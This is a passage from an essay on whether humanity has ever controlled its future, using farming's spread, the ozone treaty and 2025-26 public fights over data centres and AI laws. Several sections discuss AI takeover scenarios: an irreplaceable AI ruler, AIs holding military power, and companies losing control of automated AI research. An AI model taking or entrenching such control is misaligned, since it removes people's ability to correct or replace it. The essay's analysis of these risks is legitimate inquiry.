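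Like the meritocracy, an AI ruler would have no outside check to correct it, but it might not share the meritocracy's other faults. It might have no friends to reward or class to favour, and it might never need a successor. Bagg's argument is about people with partial interests, so it applies less strongly to a system that has none. But somebody has to choose the AI's goals, and groups would have a very strong incentive to control that choice if nobody could later reverse it. The designers might also make an honest mistake, and people might never be able to replace a badly designed AI the way voters can replace a bad government after a few years.

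Bagg's approach also suggests spreading control over a country's military AI among several institutions before machines take over soldiers' work. For example, a country could require both the legislature and a court to consent before the systems act against people at home. A future president who wanted to close the Assembly would then still need other people's cooperation, though from far fewer people than Yoon needed.

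## The spread of farming and whether humanity ever chose its future

Black voters in the South after 1965 and the crowd in Seoul each changed what happened in one country. A defender of the powerlessness argument can accept this and still make Millidge's larger claim, that humanity as a whole has never controlled its future and so could not lose control of it to AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, illustrates this claim with farming. He looks back ten thousand years and says nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common, that disease would spread, or that social hierarchies and divisions between the sexes would become stricter. He thinks nobody really chose the modern world either, or even understood the change while it was happening.

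### How farming reached Europe

The best evidence about how farming spread comes from Europe. *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe* dates the first farming societies in Western Asia to about 11,000 years ago. Farming had reached south-eastern Europe by about 9,000 years ago, and almost everyone on the European mainland farmed by about 5,000 years ago.

Archaeologists long disagreed about whether foragers learned farming from their neighbours or farmers moved in and took over the land. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated both processes in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* and compared the results with ancient DNA from 618 people and with the speed at which farming spread, about 1 km a year. The simulations fitted the evidence only if farmers and foragers rarely had children together and fewer than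 one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year. So farming seems to have crossed most of Europe mainly because farmers' descendants kept moving onto new land.

At 1 km a year, the frontier moved about 25 km in a generation and took 3,000 years to cover 3,000 km. Farming families made decisions about their own fields and children, but none could have seen what was happening to the continent, let alone decided it.

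We can't tell from DNA what the foragers wanted. They may have refused to farm, or the farmers may have kept them off the good land. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* notes that resident foragers kept living alongside the farmers. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* reports that the change to farming was gradual in the Baltic region and that incoming farmers left little or no genetic trace there, which suggests that local people took up farming themselves.

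Some groups rejected farming or gave up part of it. On the coasts of Sweden, people lived mainly by hunting seals and fishing for centuries after farmers had settled nearby. In parts of Britain, people seem to have largely given up growing cereals after about 3300 BC and returned to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. Archaeologists disagree about how widespread this was. These communities probably chose how to live, at least for a while, but they only delayed or interrupted farming in their own areas. Crops were common in Britain again by the later Bronze Age.

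Farming was often bad for people's health. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked it to poorer nutrition and more disease. Its effect on equality is less clear. Land, herds and stored grain are easy to pass on to children, which helps some families stay richer than others. But many early farming villages had houses of similar size, and large differences in wealth often appeared much later. Some foraging societies were also very unequal. On the north-west coast of North America, people who lived largely on salmon had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Garfinkel's list therefore combines changes that sometimes happened thousands of years apart and may have had different causes, although it is hard to find anyone who chose the overall result.

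### Why an unhealthy practice could win

Farming made people less healthy, but it could still spread because it produced more food from the same land. The model that LaPolice and colleagues used starts with foragers living at a twentieth of the farmers' population density. On that assumption, a valley that supported 50 foragers could support 1,000 farmers. If half the farmers were too ill to fight, the other 500 would still outnumber all 50 foragers ten to one.

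In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that foragers who came into conflict with growing farming populations gradually had to move away, die or start farming. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. People with Stone Age technology could not have held a worldwide discussion about whether to farm, much less enforced the result.

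Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and competition alone does not make a future evolutionary. Countries hold elections deliberately, for example, so competition between politicians can be part of a future that people chose. He also counts a future as chosen if it is a compromise that the most powerful actors would have accepted, even if none got exactly what they wanted.

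Like Bales's idea of disenfranchisement, this standard ignores how many people have a say, so a few dictators could choose humanity's future.

Garfinkel thinks no generation can really choose the future while competition is strong or values drift a good deal at random. He allows that some people, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence. In an online discussion of his argument, someone pointed out that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, even though southern China has a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences like this can last and matter. But he guessed that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did. Even if this intuition is right, culture could still have had a large effect.

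People today also do many things that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Constitutions and religions can last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

He suspects this freedom may be temporary. Most people now have more than they need to survive, so they can give up some advantages. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every uncompetitive practice. If economic growth eventually reaches its limits, population growth could push people back towards subsistence, and slower technological change would give competition more time to eliminate such practices. This prediction is weaker for humans because birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. It could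 apply more strongly to digital minds, which might copy themselves as fast as they could pay for computers.

### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could allow a civilisation to choose its future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give someone an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination.** Separate groups could agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
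- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

None of these would guarantee that people choose well, or choose at all. People would also need to know a lot about the long-run effects of their choices. The first farmers could hardly have foreseen that farming would lead to empires, even if they had been able to vote on it.

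If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, then the probability that all three are absent is a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that no lasting world government will form. If none does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that strong coordination will also fail, and if both are absent, a 75% chance that defence won't have a strong enough advantage. Multiplying these gives at least a 42% chance that competition will decide the future, assuming humanity doesn't go extinct first. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He thinks someone would need to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold to dismiss the possibility.

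Each condition is hard to achieve or risky. A world government might become a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that such a tyranny could be unusually stable, because its leaders would have no freer countries to compare themselves with and no rivals to keep up with. Coordination requires countries to trust one another. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give that country 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. The land makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

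Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke an agreement, but somebody would still have to detect the cheating. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software to check that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The software had to look legitimate while secretly accepting fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead.

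Advanced AI might help by enforcing agreements, or by preserving a set of goals for as long as its computers lasted. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had decided on the goals.

### The ozone treaty

Assadi's own example of successful coordination between states is the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, fire extinguishers and spray cans. When CFCs reach the upper atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, countries adopted the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer. In 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on the chemicals. It took effect in 1989, and every country eventually joined it.

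Since 2010, the Protocol and its amendments have banned the production of the most damaging chemicals for uses that release them into the air, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. Developing countries may still make very limited amounts of some milder substitutes until 2040. Braun (2023) reports in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* that the ban has covered nearly 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals.

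Ozone damage is worst over Antarctica, where the size of the ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. In 2025 the hole covered an average of 7.23 million square miles at the height of the season. That was about 30% smaller than the largest hole on record, in 2006, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). But in 2026 it averaged about 9.6 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributed the larger hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the wind that circles Antarctica and traps cold air there.

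A better test of the treaty than those two years alone is how large the hole would have been in the same weather with more of the chemicals in the air. NOAA quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had been as common as at their peak in 2000. This probably understates the treaty's effect, because without it the chemicals would presumably have become even more common after 2000.

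A 2022 United Nations assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. But the negotiators had exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected only 0.5% to leak and thought this use would decline. Instead, it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and Reimann and colleagues estimate that about 3.6% typically leaks. They calculate that if this continues, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 rather than 2066.

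Scientists discovered the problem partly because air measurements implied much higher emissions of carbon tetrachloride than the expected leaks could explain. Countries have changed the treaty before, and they can change it again to close the loophole. In 2016 they extended it to another group of substitutes, which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. Being able to notice and correct mistakes is an important part of control, and the treaty's members can do both, though they have been slow to do so here.

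The Montreal Protocol seems to meet the definition of control that Chin and colleagues proposed, since its members set a difficult but achievable goal and have largely reached it. So humans have deliberately controlled at least one thing on a global scale. Governments, scientists and chemical companies did most of the work, but ordinary people also had some influence. American shoppers bought far fewer spray cans after scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

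It is much harder to say how often humanity could repeat this success. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says people consider the treaty a rarity, and several conditions help explain why. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Air measurements were also likely to reveal large-scale cheating.

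Perhaps most importantly, countries lost little power by giving up CFCs. A ban might make refrigerators slightly more expensive, whereas a band that refused to farm might lose its land to farmers. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions are higher now than when countries signed the first climate treaty in 1992. Countries would probably find it even harder to agree to give up something that wins wars. So the ozone treaty is good evidence that humanity can sometimes remove a particular danger, but only weak evidence that it could resist strong competitive pressure for centuries.

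### Hanson on descendants who don't share our values

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about the distant future, argues that people who fear AI would also be horrified by the future they should expect without it. He says human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He expects that pace to become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so, which would fit a thousand years of change at today's pace into less than twenty years. Our descendants would then probably have values very different from ours, and some of us might still be alive when they became more powerful than us.

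On this view, AI adds little to a loss that was coming anyway. Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely than a whole society that changed together to respect the property of humans it no longer needed. In the slower scenario, he thinks older people might retire and live on their investments.

One reply is that human biology limits how far human values can drift. Garfinkel thinks biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because people will design them to fill human roles, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that AIs could be useful in a human economy without having human values, and that laws might not restrain AIs that hold most of the military power.

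Carlsmith also doubts that Hanson's conclusion follows, even if Hanson is right about drift. If our descendants' values would make the future worthless in our eyes, that seems to be a reason to want more influence over their values rather than to worry less about AI. Carlsmith is uneasy about this too, because trying to control later generations' values can be a kind of tyranny. Some changes in values may not be drift. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery was wrong, he might have agreed, and then he would have had no reason to regret its abolition. Hanson thinks such reasoning has played little part in how values have changed.

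Hanson's argument also confuses a loss of control by people now living with a loss of control by later generations. When a granddaughter votes against everything her grandmother believed in, the grandmother has lost some influence over her country's future, but the granddaughter hasn't. Human values may change completely over ten generations while the people of each generation can still vote, strike and repeal the laws they inherited. Under AI rule, later generations would lose that ability. The argument shows that people now living may have little control over what comes after them, but not that future people would lose nothing under AI rule.

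Hanson also credits the public with considerable power. He says that about fifty years ago people had an unusually vivid picture of a future with nuclear energy "and basically voted no". He thinks something similar has happened with human genetic engineering, and he worries that people may now stop AI and then every later change, until progress ends. If he is right about nuclear energy, ordinary people together helped hold back a major technology despite its economic advantages.

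The nuclear case is less clear than this suggests, because high costs also stopped many reactors and France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Rejecting a technology also requires less control than steering the future does, because it doesn't settle what will happen instead. Still, anyone who worries that the public might stop progress can't easily claim that it has no collective power.

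### Losing the chance to gain control

Another reply to Garfinkel is that, although humanity has never controlled its future, AI rule would take away its potential to gain control. Suppose a ten-year-old girl is due to inherit a house when she turns eighteen, but a trustee gives it away. She has lost a great deal, even though she never controlled the house. Humanity may be in a similar position, since people have only recently become able to communicate and make agreements across the whole world.

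Some people make the stronger claim that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so deciding how this happens is humanity's first and last opportunity to shape the future. The participant who suggested this to Garfinkel admitted that it was less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But he thought the stakes were high enough that it might be reasonable to act as if it were true. This resembles the argument for voting despite the tiny odds of changing the result, and it has the same weakness. As Garfinkel points out, people might not choose anything better than what would have happened otherwise.

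People could also waste the chance even if every AI obeyed them. Garfinkel compares this possibility to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because of politics rather than the technology's design.

If one generation took control by fixing its values permanently, its descendants could live comfortably in a future somebody else had chosen, like those of the brilliant founder who wrote an unchangeable constitution. It seems better to hope that each generation can change course and pass that ability on. People now would have less control over the distant future, but they would avoid making everyone after them powerless.

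The value of this potential to Millidge's median person depends on whether people would use it through institutions she has a part in, and she can't be sure they would.

Garfinkel offers a different reason to object to AI rule, based on people's control over their own lives rather than over the distant future. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep most humans in a simulated world without their knowledge. He suggests that these people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as foragers had twenty thousand years ago, since the foragers had almost none, but that they have much less control over their own lives.

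Comfortable AI rule could be different, since people might know exactly who governed them and still choose their homes, friends and beliefs. But the foragers also made decisions as a group. A band could decide where to camp next or drive out a man who bullied the others, and usually no outside power could overrule it. Nobody in the band could have prevented the spread of farming, yet its members would have lost something important if a stranger had gained the power to overrule any of their decisions, even if he rarely used it.

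## Public influence over AI development in 2025 and 2026

People who want to change how companies build AI have to get past owners, courts and several levels of government, whereas a forager band usually had nobody above it. In an online exchange about gradual disempowerment, one participant doubted that most citizens of a democracy, even acting together, could reliably overcome the legal protections in their way and get a data centre switched off (a large building full of computers that run AI systems). The participant thought that even a supermajority might fail and would certainly be slow. They also thought this lack of control had little to do with AI, since companies already ignore some laws and a few people already hold most of the power.

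Another participant replied that a supermajority could do it fairly reliably if it cared a great deal, because members of Congress would want to please so many voters and could pass a law, perhaps even against the president's wishes. If a supermajority failed because it left out powerful people, that would show that humans share power unequally, not that humans as a whole lack it.

American law makes it hard to act against a single company. The Constitution forbids laws that punish a named party without a trial, and it requires the government to pay for property it takes. But Congress could set a safety standard that the company's data centre failed to meet, or buy the building and close it.

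The president matters more than the second participant allowed. In April 2024 large majorities in both houses of Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year, until the American business was sold, and the app kept running. The case shows that a president can delay a law that Congress passed and the Court upheld. It doesn't show how much a determined public could do, because the public was divided over the ban.

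### Local votes on data centres

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about proposed data centres, which are easier to stop than ones already running, but even then a local victory may not last. In the summer of 2025, residents of Tucson, Arizona, packed public meetings to oppose the water and power use of Project Blue, a large complex planned just outside the city. The developer wanted the city to annex the site and supply the water, and in August the city council unanimously refused. The developer kept the site, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water, and in December won state regulators' approval for its power contract. Residents without public office or great wealth changed the project's design by putting pressure on an elected council, but they did not stop it from going ahead.

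In November 2026 many communities voted directly on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives rather than as proposals from elected officials. A campaign group called Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the companies clearly had more money and still lost almost everywhere.

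In Joliet, Illinois, Black and Latino residents had fought for years against pollution from warehouses and trucks. When the city voted on data centres, nearly 80% chose to restrict them. Voters in Kansas went further. One measure there imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A later council therefore can't overturn the ban, which protects it from the kind of workaround the developer found in Tucson, although a developer can still go to the next county.

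The restrictions voters placed on data centres were narrower than the bans reported in headlines. Many apply only to facilities that draw more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, and some expire after a set period, such as 180 days. State laws often protect projects that already have approvals. National Law Review suggests that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because the new limits will reduce competition somewhat.

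On this evidence, the first participant was largely right about existing data centres. Forty communities voted for limits, but the protections that participant had described largely shielded approved projects. The second participant was right about future data centres, because large local majorities got most of what they voted for within months. It is too early to say how much less companies will build. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*, predicted after the elections that about 10% of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States, or 80 to 100 of them, "will not happen now". But this was a guess about the effect of the elections as a whole, including the change of control in Congress.

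### The Texas pause

Rural Texans had no such local vote. State lawmakers have taken so much authority from local governments that in most unincorporated areas a county can regulate only a data centre's drainage, floodway construction, septic tanks and driveways, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More rural revolt stuff*. Residents who wanted to stop a project had to pressure the state.

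The governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, was an unlikely ally for opponents of data centres. In 2015 he had signed a law exempting large data centres from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". One of his biggest supporters, the head of a company building data centres across the state, gave him $500,000 in 2026. That company owned land near the home of Mason McAllister, a 34-year-old in North Texas who had voted for Abbott before. McAllister started Save Rural Texas to organise opponents of data centres into a voting bloc. By August about 1,000 people subscribed to its newsletter, and several Republican chairs in rural counties had written to ask Abbott for a special session of the legislature, according to reports quoted in Off the Kuff's *The “rural revolt”*.

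Abbott changed course over the summer. In June he called for an end to the tax break and for a ban on AI data centres in rural neighbourhoods. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, and none could connect until the audit was finished. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

Texas officials had good reasons besides public protest to slow the growth of data centres. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that companies had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, while Texas's record demand was 91 gigawatts. Some data centres had also failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) adds that a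 2025 law had prompted most of the steps regulators began before the governor intervened. So Texas would probably have made it harder to connect to the grid even if nobody had protested.

Several details are hard to explain by concerns about the grid alone. The audit included questions about noise, lighting and traffic, which matter to neighbours but don't affect the power supply. The September order covered permits for air pollution and for stormwater at building sites. Abbott was also running for a fourth term in a close election and needed large rural majorities. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* attributes the pause both to rural opposition and to the surge in requests for power. It seems likely that the grid gave Abbott a reason to order some kind of review, and that residents' opposition explains much of its breadth and timing.

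National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) points out that the August order might not cover projects with their own power plants or projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. In October, two advocacy groups found that the environmental agency's automated system had kept approving some construction permits during the pause. The agency suspended 17 approvals and required applicants to use paper forms.

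Then, on 3 November, Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects but didn't plan to publish its findings until 10 December. One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, wants to build. Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause once the election was over.

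This is fairly good evidence that fear of voters had sustained the permit freeze, though a governor about to leave office may have other reasons to settle pending business. Similarly, Congress let the programme for mothers and infants lapse in the 1920s after it stopped fearing American women's votes.

It is less clear that Abbott lost the election because of data centres. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Data centers are driving some conservative Texas voters away from the GOP*, found only a handful of conservative voters in Hood County who planned to vote for Democrats or stay at home. A Hood County resident who couldn't recall ever voting for a Democrat told another reporter that she would not vote for Abbott again because he had "sold Texans out to big business". But Democrats won or led in every statewide race in Texas that year, so Abbott might have lost anyway.

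The residents' gains now depend on Hinojosa. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections. She can replace Abbott's orders on her first day. Twenty-three of the 31 state senators already support a bill to repeal the tax break, but laws passed in the spring generally won't take effect until September. Since winning, Hinojosa has also reassured businesses that she doesn't hate data centres. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected her victory to make building in Texas more expensive, but not to restrict it much.

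*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa complained in July that data centres did as they pleased and that the people "have no power". This fairly described what a single county resident could do about a data centre next door, but it was less true of rural voters as a group, whose discontent had already begun to influence the governor.

### State AI laws and the money against them

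Local fights over data centres are about noise, water and electricity bills as much as AI, so laws on AI itself are a more direct test of public influence. New York's RAISE Act changed substantially between the legislature's vote and the final text. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies developing the most expensive AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

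Technology companies and investors lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, who proposed replacing much of the bill with text from a milder California law. The version she and the legislature agreed on in December 2025 kept the safety plans and the 72-hour reports, and added a state office to oversee the companies. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Lobbying probably explains much of this, although Hochul may also have wanted the state's rules to match California's. The public had little direct part in the negotiations. Legislators could expect voters to approve of safety rules, but few voters would have noticed which clauses were removed.

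Bores then ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president and major technology investors, paid for advertisements against him. Groups partly funded by the AI company Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores lost in June 2026 with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

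Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives reasons to doubt that the industry's money decided the race. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million, but groups that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, was always the favourite. He had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. Whatever decided the race, it gives some support to Millidge's picture of politics, because although residents cast the votes, a few rich donors and companies paid for most of what they heard about the candidates.

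Such spending may be meant to frighten other politicians, and the evidence that it works is mixed. Leading the Future seems to have been copying a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 Brown ran again, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and won by 50% to 45.1%, as FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. Elon Musk spent about $212 million supporting the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, another of the statewide races in which Democrats won or led. Large sums evidently don't guarantee a result when voters care about an issue, but they may work better on a technical bill that hardly anybody is following.

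Pressure from the federal government can also defeat a state bill. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican state senator. Many factors affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop most Republican voters from supporting him. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

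Lawsuits by Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department led Colorado to replace its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the new law removes many important requirements for safety and testing. The ability to contest decisions therefore protects companies too, and they can usually afford better lawyers than people who want stricter rules. But companies don't always get their way. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto.

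### Polls and federal rules

Most Americans say they want the government to regulate AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Including this tradeoff makes the result more informative than a simple yes to safety, but the question didn't specify any particular rule or how much slower development would be.

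Poll results on data centres also depend on the question. In an exit poll in November 2026, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, but someone could give that answer and still support one elsewhere. In a University of Houston poll in October, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limiting the number of data centres in the whole state, which is harder to explain as a wish to have them built somewhere else.

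Neither result measures how much people care, which was the second participant's main condition. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters said that limiting construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue to them. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters often overstate how much an issue mattered to them when a pollster names it, but these figures suggest that concern about AI had spread well beyond specialists.

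Congress has so far responded more by refusing to block state AI rules than by making its own. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote was a defeat for the industry, but state officials protecting their own powers probably did more to cause it than ordinary voters did.

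President Trump pursued much the same goal without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and he denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary from AI Central, notes that the accord is 308 words long and has no deadlines or penalties.

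The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The original FRONTIER Act bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements for the most advanced models. One of its sponsors is now rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without her Republican co-author. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law as of early December.

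A year and a half of inaction suggests that voters find it easier to stop something than to get a complicated law passed. A town can vote against a building with a single ballot question, but rules for testing AI models need experts to write them, and many people who know more than the voters can weaken them along the way. The inaction doesn't show that the public is powerless, since American institutions make change slow even when large majorities want it.

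### What the employees' letter achieved

The people who build AI understand it in detail, and companies would struggle to replace them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of the results. The signatories argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not call for a pause.

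The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, many of whom were not ordinary employees. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes doubts among some signatories. A Google researcher thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

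The employers responded quickly to the letter. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace the development of AI, and Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. By mid-September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. The employees shouldn't be credited with persuading Amodei, who had signed the letter himself. But the signatures may have helped by showing people at each company that many of their rivals shared their worry, which makes it easier to propose slowing down together.

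The government gave the employees much less than they asked for in their letter. They wanted international tools, but the September accord covers only controls inside each company. A public campaign called Team Human has since begun demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, which is more than the employees requested. The campaign is too new to judge.

The employees could also have applied more pressure by threatening to quit. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. He was chief executive again within days. The 2026 letter contained no such threat, and with so many senior executives among its signatories, it could hardly have been an ultimatum to the companies. A refusal to work would also be less likely to succeed this time, since each company would fear that its rivals would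 carry on. Researchers may not have this leverage for long, because the letter is about the automation of their own jobs.
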